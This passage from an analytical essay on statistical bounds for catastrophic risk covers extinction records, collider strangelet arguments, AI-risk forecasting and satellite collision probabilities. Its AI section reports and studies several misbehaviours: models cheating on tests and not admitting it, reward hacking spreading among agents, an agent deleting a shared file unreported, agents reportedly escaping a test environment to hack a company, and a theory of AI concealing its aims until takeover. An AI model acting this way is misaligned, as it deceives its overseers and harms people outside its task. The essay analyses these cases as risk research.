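The correction is small under the first model. If the event takes 20,000 years on average, the one-in-a-million bound rises from 0.0069% to 0.0073% a year. Even if the average wait is far longer than 200,000 years, that bound rises only to 0.0083%, or 1 in 12,000, and the weaker bound rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000.

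The correction stays small because observers in a dangerous world would have a short history. Suppose that a species typically goes extinct after 1,000 years and that the crucial event takes a million years on average. Nearly every such species dies out before the event, and the few that reach it do so after about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would find a record of roughly that length, so a record of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate.

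The fixed-time model removes this possibility of an early success. If observers always take τ (tau) years to appear, the first τ years of survival tell them nothing, and the likelihood becomes

e^(−μ(t − τ))

If τ is 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of the record count, and the 1/10 bound rises to about 1 in 2,200 a year. If τ equals t, the likelihood is 1 for every μ, and survival provides no evidence about the extinction rate. The second and third models give nearly the same result if early observers are almost impossible under them.

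Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed-time model implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who believes humanity was this lucky should also consider that observers may have appeared unusually early, and it seems overconfident to give that an even smaller chance. They also note that modern behaviour, such as symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some Africans were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago. If the timing could vary by more than 100,000 years, it probably wasn't fixed.

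They also checked their bound against evidence less subject to this bias. The highest estimate they cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Both figures are consistent with the bound, although each depends on a choice of reference class.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks that no correction is needed. He imagines Jack, who lives on a planet where volcanic eruptions can end all life, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars. Jill learns that Jack's planet has gone many generations without a fatal eruption, and reasonably concludes that such eruptions are rare there. Thomas argues that Jack should conclude the same. Although Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption, his planet has lasted long enough for him to exist, which is itself evidence that such eruptions are rare.

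A likelihood function can't settle this dispute, because the two sides calculate the likelihood differently. Thomas counts the existence of observers as part of the evidence, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction takes it as given. In the fixed-time case with τ = t, Thomas's approach gives the original curve, e^(−μt), and the correction gives a flat line. But under the single-event model, the choice changes the bound by less than a factor of two.

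Whichever approach is right, the bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or declined over the whole record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore exclude dangers that our ancestors did not face, including nuclear weapons, man-made climate change, biotechnology and artificial general intelligence. About 80 years with nuclear weapons and no extinction would give a 1/10 bound as high as 2.9% a year. They conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this judgement is far more speculative. In one illustration, they take President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction. The risk for that year would then be more than four times their highest bound, but neither the one-in-three chance nor the 0.1% comes from a likelihood.

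### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless on Earth because it would repel other nuclei, but a stable, negatively charged one might attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the planet.

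Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei that travel close to the speed of light, and they have hit the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it, for billions of years. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, calculated that about 10^28 iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. If even one lunar collision had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would have turned into strange matter.

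A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast, however, and might break up before it stopped. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the number of collisions by a million, which leaves 10^22. If the chance per collision were higher than 1 in 10^22, we would expect at least one disaster on the Moon. The chance of a disaster at RHIC is therefore below

2 × 10^11 / 10^22 = 2 × 10^(−11)

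This figure depends on which lunar collisions are similar enough to those at RHIC. In the table, "gold" includes all nuclei with more than 70 protons.

| Comparable collisions on the Moon | Number after allowing for break-up | Bound for RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10^22 | 2 × 10^(−11) |
| "Gold" on iron, lower energy | 10^17 | 2 × 10^(−6) |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^16 | 10^(−5) |
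| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^11 | 1 |

The last row is closest to what RHIC would do, and it gives no bound. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they thought that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough for the comparison.

These bounds are also less strongly supported than the extinction bounds. At the value where we expect one disaster on the Moon, the probability of seeing none is e^(−1), or 37%, and a relative likelihood of 37% is hardly evidence against a hypothesis. To reduce the relative likelihood to one in a million, each bound would have to be about 14 times as high.

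### Supernovae

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, worried about a flaw in the argument from the Moon. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and break apart in the soil. In the worst case, dangerous strangelets would all survive at RHIC despite never surviving on the Moon.

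They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space because a few of these collisions are nearly head-on. Let p be the chance that one collision produces a slow, dangerous strangelet.

1. Over 10 billion years, such collisions would leave about 10^(−41) × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of a galaxy.
2. A star like the Sun forms from the gas in about 10^57 cubic centimetres, so it would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets.
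3. A strangelet would eventually destroy its star in an explosion resembling a supernova. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, this would happen about 2.5 × 10^16 × p times a year.
4. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again. The rate in step 3 must therefore be below 0.0025 a year, so p is below 10^(−19).
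5. RHIC would produce 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so the chance of a disaster is below 2 × 10^(−9) a year, or 2 × 10^(−8) over ten years.

If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to cause such explosions, the bound could be 100 times weaker, at 2 × 10^(−6).

This argument also has a gap. If a strangelet lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years it takes a star to form, it would decay harmlessly in space but have time at RHIC to stop and then start growing. The supernova rate would then place no limit on the risk at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues thought this assumption contrived, and the worst case for the Moon "bizarre", but conceded that someone willing to make such assumptions could avoid every purely empirical bound. They relied mainly on theory. For example, they extrapolated from earlier experiments to estimate the chance of RHIC producing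 one typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10^(−35).

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent argued more generally that nobody can derive a bound from data alone. Anyone who claims that a risk is below some tiny number, he argued, needs to be at least that sure of every assumption behind it. Among other gaps, he found that the Moon argument fails, even without any bizarre assumption, if dangerous strangelets come only from collisions between two very heavy nuclei, because such collisions are too rare on the Moon to give a useful limit.

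### An expected 120 deaths

In a later paper, Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted the bounds for the sake of argument and asked whether they were low enough. The world had about 6 billion people at the time, so a probability of 2 × 10^(−8) corresponds to

2 × 10^(−8) × 6 × 10^9 = 120 expected deaths

The weakest useful bound from the Moon, 10^(−5), allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent stressed that these figures are not estimates, since the true risk may well be zero. But he thinks that if a bound is meant to reassure without further argument, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. He doubted that RHIC would have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and most people consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain.

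Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which deemed unacceptable an annual risk above one in a million of an accident killing about five people. That limit equals 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Applying the same limit to human extinction gives a maximum risk of roughly 10^(−15) a year, about two million times stricter than Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10^(−9). He suggested a maximum of 10^(−22) if future generations count too.

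The physicists had not made such comparisons. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their bound allowed up to a 63% chance of destroying Earth in that time. According to Kent, the first version of the Brookhaven review called a bound of 1 in 5,000 "a comfortable margin of error". After he objected, its authors removed the phrase and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. In Royall's terms, they went back to reporting the evidence and left others to decide what to do. Kent complained that the government had already authorised the collider on the basis of the first version, and that he knew of no attempt to seek its approval again.

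One reply to Kent is that he ignores the benefits of the experiment. He partly accepts this, but answers that benefits could make a risk worth taking without making it negligible. Another reply is that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, which he puts at around 10^(−9) a year. He doesn't see why an unavoidable danger should excuse an avoidable one. His argument seems right about the bounds taken alone, but much less damaging to the physicists' theoretical case, which he did not examine.

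### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned Kent's worry about assumptions into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

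Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues address the objection that a flaw could also mean the risk is lower than reported. They reply that a figure already so close to zero can hardly fall further.

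Physicists sometimes make serious mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the argument's bound of 2 × 10^(−8).

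Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since observers can find themselves only on planets that survived. To avoid this bias, they used Earth's age, arguing that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. From this they derived a bound of 10^(−12) a year for accelerators. Ord and colleagues presented this as the correction of a flaw that had gone unnoticed during RHIC's first five years. But Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, had objected that the correction contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough to produce observers doesn't depend on when it formed, so Earth's late formation is no evidence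 that catastrophes are rare.

Ord and colleagues' formula brings back the prior that the bounds were meant to avoid. Their estimate of P(not A) has some basis in frequencies. One study they cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, though many flawed papers are never retracted. But P(X | not A) is a person's prior probability of catastrophe, based on whatever they know apart from the safety argument. Ord and colleagues admit that we have "very little idea" what it should be.

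The table shows how much depends on it, using the supernova bound as the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound and an assumed 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 × 10^(−5) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 × 10^(−7) |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 × 10^(−8) |
| 0 | 2 × 10^(−8) |

A physicist who trusts the theoretical case against strangelets will choose a row near the bottom, and someone who distrusts it will choose one near the top. Comparing likelihoods can't settle their disagreement, because "the argument is flawed" is a composite hypothesis that includes short-lived strangelets, arithmetic errors and mistakes nobody has imagined.

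Independent safety arguments would help, since all of them would have to fail at once. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine at CERN near Geneva, for giving three successive reasons why black holes would be harmless. But if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths and the analysis had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the analysis, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^(−40), according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but nobody can be that sure that an argument is sound.

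Some critics feared that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This answer is sensible, but it relies on a prior based on indifference.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before we can ignore it, and he applies this to extinction caused by AI. He suggests 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a crude upper limit for an acceptable risk. He thinks the probabilities for AI will have to come from experts' rough assessments, as they often do elsewhere. But experts can disagree widely even about a machine they have built. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded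 in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100.

This problem affects the natural extinction bound less than the collider bounds, because the extinction bound is a much weaker claim. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for it is flawed, and that the annual risk would then be as high as 1 in 100. This adds only 1 in 100,000 to the annual risk, well below the bound of 1 in 14,000. It is harder to justify calling the bound "almost guaranteed". Suppose someone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to the fixed-time model with τ = t, in which survival is no evidence, and thinks that under that model the risk is as likely to be above 1 in 14,000 as below it. If they take the existence of observers as given, they should put the chance that the bound is wrong at 1 in 2,000 or more. That is at least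 500 times the one in a million that the likelihood curve seems to imply.

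## What a likelihood report on AI catastrophe could contain

"AI will cause a catastrophe" is a composite hypothesis, made up of more specific theories of catastrophe, so a likelihood report can't give it a single likelihood until someone decides how much weight each theory gets.

### Two theories of one catastrophe

Suppose the evidence E is that the newest AI models cheat less in safety tests than older models did, and that AI could cause a catastrophe in only two ways. Under the open misbehaviour theory, developers never find a way to stop AI systems breaking rules, and the systems eventually become too powerful to control. Under the concealment theory, AI systems hide their aims until they are strong enough to take over, so they behave better in tests as they become more capable. Say that E has a probability of 0.2 under open misbehaviour, 0.9 under concealment, and 0.5 if AI will not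 cause a catastrophe. Then

P(E | catastrophe) = w × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.2

where w is the probability that a catastrophe, if one is coming, will happen through concealment.

| Weight w on concealment | P(E given catastrophe) | What E favours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.76 | Catastrophe, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.34 | No catastrophe, by 1.5 to 1 |

Two people can accept all three likelihoods and still disagree about whether less cheating is good news, because the likelihoods don't determine the weight w, which is a prior. Without w, a report could give only a range for the likelihood ratio of catastrophe to no catastrophe, from 0.4 to 1.8.

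Readers also can't combine studies of a composite hypothesis by multiplying their likelihoods. With equal weights, P(E | catastrophe) is 0.55. If a second independent study finds the same thing, multiplying gives 0.55² = 0.30, but the probability of both findings given catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.43. The figures differ because the first study shifts the weight on concealment from 50% to 82%.

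A better report lists the likelihood of each specific theory and leaves the weights to the reader. It could also give the composite hypothesis the likelihood of its best-fitting member, here 0.9. Either way, someone has to supply the 0.2 and the 0.9, which are invented for this example. Anyone could calculate the likelihoods for the 300 clean trials from the statistical model. Theories of AI catastrophe are rarely precise enough for that, so their supporters have to estimate how probable the evidence is under each theory, and critics can dispute those estimates much as they dispute priors.

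### Years without a catastrophe

The most obvious evidence is that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Suppose one theory puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 0.1%. Each uneventful year favours the lower figure by

0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11

and ten such years favour it by 1.11^10, or 2.8 to 1. It would take 20 years to reach the ratio of 8 that Royall called fairly strong evidence. If the 10% theory were true, there would be an 88% chance of a catastrophe in that time, so waiting is a dangerous way to find out.

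Many people who fear AI expect the danger to begin only once AI reaches some capability, such as outperforming humans at nearly everything. If no system has reached that capability under either theory, the uneventful record has a probability of 1 under both, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 however long the record is. If there is instead a 10% chance under both theories that some system reached it a year ago, the past year favours the lower figure by only 1.01 to 1.

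*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, bases a general argument on this. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give it about the same value on the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid strike is canonical because observations of orbits would lead everyone to about the same figure even if no asteroid had ever hit Earth. The essay claims that rival theories of AI predict the record so far equally well, which it calls evidential screening, and concludes that the posterior odds must equal the prior odds.

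Let h be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe once it reaches the dangerous capability. If no system has reached it and we have no other evidence, the relative likelihood is 1 for every h from 0 to 100%. A significance test can't reject any value of h either, so the 95% upper confidence bound is 100%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would express such ignorance as Belief and Plausibility instead of as a probability.

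The proposal to replace priors with likelihoods has a serious problem. Prior-free reports are least informative on the questions where priors cause the most trouble. Humanity's 200,000-year record is such strong evidence against high rates of natural extinction that people's priors hardly matter. For AI, people argue about priors because the evidence is weak, and weak evidence means a nearly flat likelihood function.

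### Do the essay's proofs apply to real forecasters?

The essay supports its conclusion with theorems about two ideal Bayesians. Both give lower priors to theories that take longer computer programs to express, but they use different programming languages. One language, loosely based on Yudkowsky's views, makes it easy to express theories in which AI escapes control. The other makes safer futures easier to express, and is loosely based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of building advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

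To illustrate the main theorem, suppose one Bayesian starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a group of high-risk theories and another at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a low-risk group. The high-risk theories give a 90% chance of catastrophe and the low-risk ones 1%. If the evidence can change anyone's odds by at most a factor of two, then even when it moves the two Bayesians towards each other, their probabilities of catastrophe end up at about 89.8% and 1.2%.

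The mathematics is fine, but the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The theorem begins with "If screening holds", so it can't show that screening does hold. It also requires the two priors to be far apart. The essay's support for this is the known result that the length of a program translating theories from one language into the other limits how far the priors can differ. This gives a maximum difference but no minimum, so two real frameworks could have nearly the same priors. According to the essay itself, Bostrom and Yudkowsky aren't running formal models of this kind. Yet its conclusion is presented as a proof that more data won't help, even a thousand years of safe AI.

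That claim is too strong. A thousand safe years would favour the theory with a constant yearly risk of 0.1% over the one with 10% by about 10^45 to 1. The ratio would stay at 1 only if the danger still lay in the future under both theories, and by then any theory that had predicted when the dangerous capability would arrive would probably have failed.

Theories of AI danger also predict things other than the catastrophe. Their predictions differ on whether training can make AI systems follow their designers' intentions, how quickly capabilities will improve and how governments will respond. Knowledge of these matters could help people assess the risk from AI, though less fully than orbital mechanics helps them assess the risk from asteroids.

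The essay answers that people will read such evidence in opposite ways. If an AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person concludes that capabilities are growing faster than control, and another that the warning will lead governments to regulate. This worry is reasonable, but it differs from screening. If the discovery raises one person's estimate and lowers another's, neither is using a likelihood ratio of 1. They may disagree because "catastrophe" is a composite hypothesis and they weight its members differently, as with the cheating tests. The essay also models the gap between two people's views as a random walk. The gap grows without limit if more than half of new evidence widens it, but the essay doesn't measure that share for any real pair of forecasters.

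Another argument in the essay is that if a catastrophe means the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", no finite stretch of history can establish that one has happened, since humanity might still recover. Any rule that classifies futures after a finite time will get some of them wrong, and different people may choose different rules. This problem doesn't arise for outcomes that people can check by a fixed date, such as AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050.

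The essay makes a good case that an uneventful record is weak evidence about dangers that both sides expect to come later, but it doesn't prove that evidence is useless.

### Stating probabilities for precursors in advance

The essay's remedy is to look for precursors, observable events that would come before a catastrophe. One of its examples is an AI system acquiring $100 million of computing resources illegally and without human direction. Rival camps would agree beforehand on what to conclude if the precursor happened and if it didn't.

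Suppose a high-rate theory gives some precursor a 30% chance of happening each year and a low-rate theory gives it 3%. If the precursor happens in the first year, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.03, or 10 to 1 for the high-rate theory. Each year without it favours the low-rate theory by 0.97/0.70, or about 1.39 to 1.

| Years without the precursor | Likelihood ratio in favour of the low-rate theory |
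|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 9.8 |
| 11 | 36 |

Seven years without the precursor are therefore about as informative as a single occurrence in the first year, and both can be observed without a catastrophe. The supporters must state their probabilities in advance. Otherwise, after seven years without the precursor, supporters of the high-rate theory could change their theory to fit the evidence and say they had always expected the precursor to come later.

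These ratios compare theories about the precursor. To learn about catastrophe, we also need to know how likely it is under each theory. Suppose the chance is 20% under the high-rate theory and 0.1% under the low-rate theory. A reader who thinks the theories equally probable would start with an overall estimate of 10% and lower it to 1.9% after seven quiet years. But someone could accept the 30% rate and still think catastrophe very unlikely, perhaps because the precursor would prompt governments to act. That person might even find the precursor reassuring. This is why the essay recommends that the two sides agree on the direction of the update as well as on the precursor.

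### What would have moved sceptical and concerned forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute searched for such precursors in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it recruited 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing indicators, nearly all due to resolve by 2030, that might change their minds. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

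In the table, "risk" is the median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if the indicator does or doesn't happen.

| Indicator, by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
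| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two incidents | 5% | 17% / 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| Major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
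| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row can come from different people and may not be consistent with each other. This is how the concerned group's median risk can start at 25%, stay at 25% if evaluators find the dangerous abilities, and fall to 22.8% if they don't.

The two groups made different predictions about these abilities. If evaluators found them by 2030, that would favour the concerned group's forecast over the sceptics' by 25 to 1, while a failure to find them by then would favour the sceptics' forecast by 1.3 to 1 (0.99/0.75). So these forecasters' short-term views could be tested, contrary to what strict screening would imply. But even if evaluators found the abilities, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at only 1%.

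We can also work out how strongly each group would treat an event as evidence about catastrophe by dividing its odds of catastrophe after the event by its odds before. For a sceptic whose probability of catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio is about 10 to 1 in favour of catastrophe. For a concerned participant whose probability falls from 25% to 2% on learning of a solution to alignment, it is about 16 to 1 against. The same news would not change the median sceptic's probability at all. The groups therefore disagree about likelihoods as well as priors, so publishing a single likelihood ratio for "catastrophe" would mean taking sides.

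Whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities was still the best indicator for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, while Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19 points. On average, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Most of the expected agreement would come from concerned people becoming less worried after nothing happened.

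The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year or the government required testing of AI systems before release, though both are popular subjects of debate. Each group's most informative indicator by 2030 was whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. This isn't much use to a public report, because it leaves open what would persuade those people.

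No indicator did better partly because a consistent sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The same reasoning limits the chance of a misleading likelihood ratio of k or more to 1 in k. The groups also disagreed about timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, so an uneventful 2030 would be compatible with both views. Their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

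The likelihoods may also be unstable. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group's median estimate rose to 37% if AI killed growing numbers of people in two incidents. In a forecast on the same subject that took about an hour, it fell to 17%. The wording may have differed a little, but it is worrying that the evidence raised the estimate in one forecast and lowered it in the other. With only 22 participants, many of the rankings could be due to chance.

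Most of the indicators don't resolve until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open whether the group that is more accurate by then will deserve more trust about 2100. The institute's 2022 tournament already provides some evidence. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 showed that both experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated AI's short-term progress. The superforecasters had assigned only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved. This counts against forecasts of slow progress but doesn't clearly favour any theory of catastrophe.

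### What tests of cheating measure

A likelihood report works much better for the behaviour of existing AI systems. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures on how often AI models break the rules of its cybersecurity tests, for instance by searching the internet for the answers or attacking systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. If the runs are independent, this result favours a true rate of 14.1% over 10% by about 54 to 1, and over 20% by about 270 to 1. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 17%.

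A report can use the same figures to test whether models' rates differ. GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 54 runs (11.4%), but if it and GPT-5.4 had the same true rate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur about 21% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of 7.8% is clearly lower than GPT-5.4's (p ≈ 0.002, assuming the same number of runs).

Newer models vary even more. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using,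 and didn't report it. Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times. More repeats would give a more precise rate for these scenarios but would reveal little about how the agents behave in others.

A measured rate also depends on how much cheating the testers catch. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. The US standards agency NIST checked its detections of cheating by hand, but cautioned that its figures reflect what its tool found and are not an "absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

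A rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no teammates' earlier work to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. A likelihood function based on agents working alone could therefore be very precise and still badly underestimate how often the same models would cheat in a team.

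It is hard to estimate how often AIs misbehave from public reports. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user-reported incidents of AI agents misbehaving and rates 121 as severe, but nobody knows how many uses these came from. If there were ten million uses, the rate would be 0.036%, and if there were ten billion, it would be a thousand times lower. People also choose which incidents to report.

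Getting from any of these rates to a probability of catastrophe takes a further inference. Gray Swan lists its cheating test under "Loss of control", one of its catastrophic risks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a sign of worse problems when the stakes are higher. Research that Anthropic published in August gives this view some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

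But a high cheating rate is evidence for catastrophe only if it is more probable under theories of catastrophe than under rival theories, and these tests don't measure that. A low rate, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, is good news if the danger comes from open misbehaviour, but the concealment theory also predicts a low rate. AISI found that models didn't always admit to cheating when asked, and that reading their written reasoning didn't reveal every case. It added that cheating doesn't show a humanlike intention to deceive.

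An incident in July 2026 looks more like a precursor. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. What the agents did overlaps somewhat with the abilities that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about. But its forecasters gave probabilities for what evaluators would conclude about replication, resources and shutdown, not for a break-in like this, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for the incident from their answers.

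## Belief and plausibility in place of probability

People who have to assign a probability to a danger can report a low number simply because they know little about it, and others may then take that number as evidence of safety. Engineers trying to prevent satellite collisions ran into this problem, and one of their remedies closely resembles a recent proposal for reporting AI risk.

### Probability dilution

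Before a satellite passes close to another object, its operators use tracking data to estimate how far apart the two will be. They calculate a collision probability that allows for tracking errors. The calculation centres a bell-shaped probability curve on the estimated relative position and adds up the part that lies within the two objects' combined radius. NASA typically moves a satellite if the probability is above 1 in 10,000.

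Suppose the estimated distance is 200 metres, the combined radius is 20 metres, and the tracking errors have the same standard deviation in both directions across the line of flight.

| Standard deviation of tracking errors | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 140 m | 1 in 270 |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 5,100 |
| 2,000 m | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5,000 m | 1 in 125,000 |

With errors of 40 metres, the data show that the objects will almost certainly miss, but at 140 metres a collision is a serious possibility. As the errors grow further, the curve spreads over a larger area and less of it falls within a circle 20 metres in radius, so the collision probability drops again, which engineers call probability dilution. Operators would move the satellite if the errors were 1,000 metres but leave it alone if they were 2,000 metres, even though they would know less about where it was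 going.

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman use the analogy of two cars in a large car park. If we know that the cars are at opposite ends, we can be confident that they aren't next to each other. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they probably aren't next to each other, but we have no evidence that they are far apart.

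*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) points out that dilution would make sense if the satellites themselves moved at random. If two satellites are on a collision course, a strong random push from a thruster will probably make them miss, but a random error in the radar data won't.

### The false confidence theorem

Dilution can make operators confident of a miss when a collision is coming. If the tracking errors are ten times the combined radius, the collision probability can never exceed 0.5%, even when the estimated distance is zero, so the operators will always be at least 99.5% sure of a miss.

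We can work out how often a threshold would fail. Let R be the combined radius, S the standard deviation of the errors and D the estimated distance. When S is much larger than R, the collision probability is approximately

(R² / 2S²) × e^(−D² / 2S²)

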